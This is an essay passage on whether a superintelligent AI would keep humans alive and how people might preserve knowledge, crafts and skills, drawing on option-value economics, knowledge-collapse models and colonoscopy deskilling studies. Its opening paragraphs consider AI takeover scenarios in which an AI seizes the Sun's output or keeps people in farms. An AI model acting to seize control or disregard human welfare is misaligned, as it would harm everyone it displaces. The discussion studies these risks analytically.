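Patel asked about chimpanzees, whose territory people have hardly tried to expand. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. Curiosity is part of the reason, but many people who pay for the reserves have no plans to study a chimpanzee and just think it would be wrong, or sad, to let the animals die out. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best people could hope for, Musk said he would emphasise to Grok that it should expand human consciousness. This goes beyond curiosity and amounts to asking the AI to care about people directly.

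Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the outcome would be different if the AI cared about people. Conditions on some farms have improved because people who care about chickens put pressure on the farmers, which a wish for cheap eggs would never have led them to do. They argue that, similarly, an AI that keeps people alive and well has to care about them "at least a little". Their objection to the survival argument doesn't apply to an AI that cares about people, though they think nobody yet knows how to make an AI care.

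An AI that cared even a little about people might keep them, because doing so would take so small a share of its resources. An AI that controlled the Sun's entire output and devoted a billionth of it to human welfare could give the Earth twice the sunlight it now receives. It would have to care about the right thing, though, since an AI that cared only about the number of people alive might still put them in farms.

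An AI that cares about people's welfare would keep them mainly for their own sake rather than for what they know. It would spare the violin maker even if it already had a perfect record of her craft. She would also be more useful to it as a source than to an AI that didn't care about her, because an AI that wants her life to go well needs to know what she thinks a good life is. Chakrabarti asks an AI that believes it shares human values to talk at length with a representative group of people before it replaces anyone. Such an AI would have good reason to agree, because it might have misunderstood them. An AI that wanted only squiggles would have no use for anything it learned from that conversation.

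## What is the case for preserving human knowledge, and in what form?

People who care about humanity can decide what to preserve without knowing what a superintelligence would want. Archives, seed banks, language schools and hospitals make such decisions every year, usually with too little money. They can preserve records, biological samples, living practices (skills and languages that people still use and teach), and people's ability to make judgments without an AI's help. It matters which of these the arguments support, because recordings need little attention while a school always needs teachers.

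### Paying to keep a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why irreversible losses call for caution. They considered land that its owners could develop or leave wild. If the owners leave it wild, they can still develop it later, when they know more about what the wilderness is worth, but if they develop it now, they can't act on what they learn. Leaving it wild therefore has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

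The same reasoning applies to a dying craft. Suppose it costs 1 to keep a living practice going until people find out whether they need it, and another 2 to keep it after that. There is a 5 per cent chance that it will prove to be worth 50. Someone who had to commit to the full 3 today would expect to lose 0.5 (0.05 × 50 − 3 = −0.5) and would let the craft die. Someone who can wait pays the extra 2 only if people need the craft, and expects to gain 0.05 × 48 − 1 = 1.4.

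Preserving knowledge has no option value if people can easily undo its loss. In the first version of the example, if they could revive the craft for less than 20, they would do better to let it die and pay for a revival only in the one case in 20 when they needed it. Hebrew became an everyday language again after well over a thousand years without native speakers, but Jews had gone on reading, writing and praying in it during that time. If nobody has written down or recorded a language, it cannot be revived after its last speaker dies.

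### A record or a living practice?

Suppose a record of the craft costs 0.01 and would let people recover 90 per cent of the craft's worth. The record's expected net value is 0.05 × 45 − 0.01 = 2.24, compared with 1.5 for the living practice. The living practice does better only if the record captures less than about 60 per cent of the craft's worth.

The case for recording first is even stronger when the budget is fixed and many practices are still unrecorded. Keeping one practice alive costs as much as recording 100 others. If each has the same 5 per cent chance of proving worth 50, the 100 records would match the expected value of the living practice even if they captured only 1 per cent of each practice's worth. Once every practice is recorded, spending 1 to keep one alive is justified only if its record captures less than 60 per cent of its worth. Keeping the practice alive adds 0.25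 in expected value if the record captures 90 per cent, and 1.75 if it captures 30 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a craft will one day become very valuable, so advocates could justify keeping almost anything by imagining a large enough benefit. But an archive can at least test how much of a craft its records capture. While the last practitioner is still alive, it can ask newcomers to learn the craft from the record alone and see where they fail. The papers on the gas laser would have failed this test, partly because they left out the length of one lead.

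### Frozen seeds, recorded voices and code on film

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in an Arctic mountain in 2008, stores duplicates of seeds from gene banks around the world. In 2015 ICARDA, a research centre for farming in dry regions, withdrew some of its seeds because the Syrian war had cut it off from its gene bank near Aleppo. It grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seeds back to the vault. The vault preserves the crops' genes but not farmers' knowledge of how to grow them. It also can't store cocoa, whose seeds do not survive drying and freezing. Crops stored as frozen seeds stop adapting to new diseases, and even well-stored seeds eventually lose the ability to germinate, so people have to keep growing them.

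The Endangered Languages Archive, founded in London in 2002 and now based in Berlin, holds recordings of hundreds of languages, many with transcripts and translations. The recordings preserve pronunciation, stories and songs, but linguists cannot ask a recording new questions, and it cannot produce new words for things that did not exist when the speaker was alive. In 1982, Māori communities in New Zealand began opening kōhanga reo, or "language nests", where fluent older speakers look after small children and speak Māori to them. This produces new speakers, which an archive cannot do, but it does not preserve the elders' Māori unchanged, because children alter a language as they use it.

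In 2020 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stored 21 terabytes of public software on film in a disused coal mine, also in Svalbard, with guides that explain how to read it. The film may outlast every computer now in use. But the collection does not include computers to run the software, and later readers may not be able to ask the programmers why they wrote a strange line of code.

### How good advice could erode shared knowledge

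All these collections assume that people will go on producing knowledge worth collecting. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI could stop them. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with this patient. She gains some of both by working on a difficult case. She benefits mostly from understanding her patient, while the small addition to medical knowledge mainly helps other doctors. If an AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to work on the case, and medicine loses that addition.

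Shared knowledge also goes out of date. In the model, X is the precision of that knowledge, meaning one divided by the variance of its errors. If people's efforts add an amount E in one generation, the next generation inherits

1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E)),

where Σ² measures how much the world changes in between. If X is 1 and Σ² is 0.25, knowledge falls to 0.8 in a generation without any effort. Keeping it at 1 requires E to be about 0.33.

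In the model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. As shared general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from learning about their own cases, so they put in less effort, and shared knowledge can shrink further. In the basic model, the AI's advice about each case stays just as accurate, but people can no longer use it. Real AI systems also draw on what people have shared, so their advice could get worse too.

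Whether the decline can continue to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for a little more of it falls by 1 per cent. The model has a self-sustaining collapse only if this elasticity is above 4. When little shared knowledge is left, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter and lowers the reward for effort by about 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough to maintain what remains. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

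An elasticity of 4 means that a 10 per cent cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. That is high compared with most estimates of how working hours respond to pay, which are below 1, though people may give up studying a problem more readily than paid work.

Above an elasticity of 4, the result also depends on how accurate the AI is. Up to a critical accuracy, a society with plenty of shared knowledge can maintain it, but a society whose shared knowledge falls below a certain level loses all of it. Beyond the critical accuracy, every society in the model eventually loses all its shared knowledge. Below an elasticity of 4, societies don't lose all their shared knowledge, but more accurate personal advice still leaves them with less of it.

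Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of what people learn always helps. In very large communities, however, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share their knowledge raises the critical accuracy by only a fixed amount. They also show that limiting the accuracy of the AI's advice could leave people better off in the long run. If shared knowledge has already fallen too far, the best policy is to withhold the advice until that knowledge recovers, then allow advice up to a fixed level of accuracy.

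### Would people really stop learning?

The most detailed criticism of the model is Kallel and El Louadi's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (July 2026). They accept that people who learn for their own purposes also benefit others, and that AI may weaken this effect, but they point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It probably varies between professions, because doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning. In its summary of the model, the MIT Stone Center similarly notes that mandatory training can prevent AI from eliminating shared knowledge, though not from eroding it.

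Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. But they define the elasticity as how strongly effort responds to the AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to the reward for it. Their measurement would therefore not directly show whether a profession was above the threshold.

They also object that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and cite AlphaFold as a counterexample. This criticism is fair only for the basic model, because Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI makes its own discoveries. In that version, shared knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. If AI discovered more than people stopped contributing, society might know more than before even if most individuals knew less.

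Kallel and El Louadi point out that the proposed limit on accuracy is hard to put into practice, because no company wants to make its product worse and countries would have to agree on the limit. They prefer to strengthen universities, professional bodies and open archives. They also recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make people forgetful. Many similar fears have proved exaggerated, so we should be cautious about this one, although AI, unlike writing, can work out a diagnosis.

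People might also notice when they have relied on AI too much. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model in which copying answers from an AI brings no lasting benefit to the population as a whole unless people learn for themselves when a copied answer fails. This safeguard works only if they can recognise the mistake and still know how to learn the subject. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change the results on stability. An older violin maker can keep the craft going through a decade when few young people are interested, but not through a century.

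### Fewer questions in public

Some people have already stopped sharing what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The study, by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a comparable pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

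This is good evidence that AI reduces activity on public sites, but weaker evidence that people know less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats or on company websites. The archive lost little if the site had already answered the missing questions many times, but more if they concerned new bugs. An AI company that learns from its users' conversations may still collect the solutions, but other programmers can no longer find them by searching the site.

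People may also use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and publish the results. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which AI made customer-support workers and professional writers more productive, but those studies did not measure what the workers added to public knowledge.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three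 months after.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After they had started using it, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less attentive when it is off.

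Other changes could explain at least part of the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients in the two periods also differed, although the researchers adjusted for several differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it may mean that something besides a loss of skill reduced the rate for everyone.

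A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
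|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results without AI changed significantly between the first and last phases. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The two results are compatible if AI temporarily makes doctors less attentive but does not destroy their skill. However, for the less experienced Norwegians, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

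AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Nobody has yet followed doctors who worked with AI for ten years, or who never learned to work without it.

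### Understanding and checking

People may also want to understand things for themselves, not only to use what they know. Someone who asks an AI why a bridge collapsed may get the right answer, that a bolt failed, and still not know whether a thicker bolt would have held or whether the next bridge is in danger. The AI could answer those questions too, but no list of answers would give her an engineer's understanding of how the parts of the bridge work together.

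An archive can store materials from which someone might regain understanding, but not the understanding itself. This is a reason to keep teaching people, though not necessarily by the old methods. Students might understand more from a patient AI tutor than from a crowded lecture. The argument for teaching is also limited, because nobody can understand everything, and most of us already take medicines without knowing how they work.

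People who want to direct AI have a more practical reason to keep knowledge of their own. They need it to tell when a system should be switched off. A doctor who learned everything from one AI system will tend to miss the same growths that the system misses, so at least some of the people who check a system need to have learned independently of it.

Separate institutions also help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back. In the model, local systems trained on nearby or specialised data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one subject.

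Keeping people in practice without AI can put others at risk. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. If that benefit holds in ordinary practice, a doctor who does 1,000 examinations a year and switches the AI off for 100 of them will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. Missing those adenomas would leave the patients at higher risk of cancer. Zhou's own hospital found no benefit from AI, and if there is none, switching it off would not add to the risk. Where AI does help, doctors should practise on recorded examinations as far as possible.

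Human checks may also become less useful as AI improves. No grandmaster can usefully overrule a chess program's choice of move. But choosing a goal is harder to hand over than choosing a move, and people who know nothing about medicine or farming will struggle even to say what they want from an AI in those fields. They need enough independent experts among them to explain the choices, though they don't all need to be experts.

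### Keeping something because it exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would destroy a good painting if that were the only way to make a slightly better one, but someone who values the painting itself would hesitate. Cohen did not think this reason always outweighs others, and he did not want to preserve injustice.

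His argument supports preserving living practices more directly than the argument from option value does. If a record captures everything useful about a language, option value gives no reason to also pay for keeping the language alive. But if the value lies in people talking to each other in the language, only speakers can preserve it, even if the recording is perfect.

Some practices will survive without any effort to preserve them because people value having a human do them. Wei observes in *What's left for humans?* that people enjoy watching Usain Bolt run although cars are much faster, and that amateur chess can be more satisfying to watch than a game between two superhuman programs. Handmade violins may find buyers for the same reason, but few people will pay for someone to calculate an insurance premium by hand.

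One objection to Cohen's advice is that many things we now want to preserve replaced something valuable. Medieval builders pulled down older churches to make room for some of the cathedrals we admire, and if they had always followed his advice, we would have fewer of them. Cohen can answer that a large enough improvement justifies the loss, but he offers no formula for how large it must be.

People who believe that only welfare matters have a deeper objection. In their view, a craft or language has no value apart from what it does for people's lives, and money spent on a workshop that nobody enjoys would do more good in a clinic. They can still support a great deal of preservation, because many people would feel the loss of their grandparents' language deeply. But if everyone would be just as happy without a particular craft or language, they see no reason to preserve it, while Cohen would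 still consider its disappearance a loss.

The welfare objection is most persuasive when the people who would have to do the preserving don't want to. Keeping a practice alive, unlike storing an archive, takes up somebody's working life. A foundation can offer a violin maker's apprentice a wage and a workshop, but if he would rather become a nurse, the value of the craft does not give anyone the right to make him stay.
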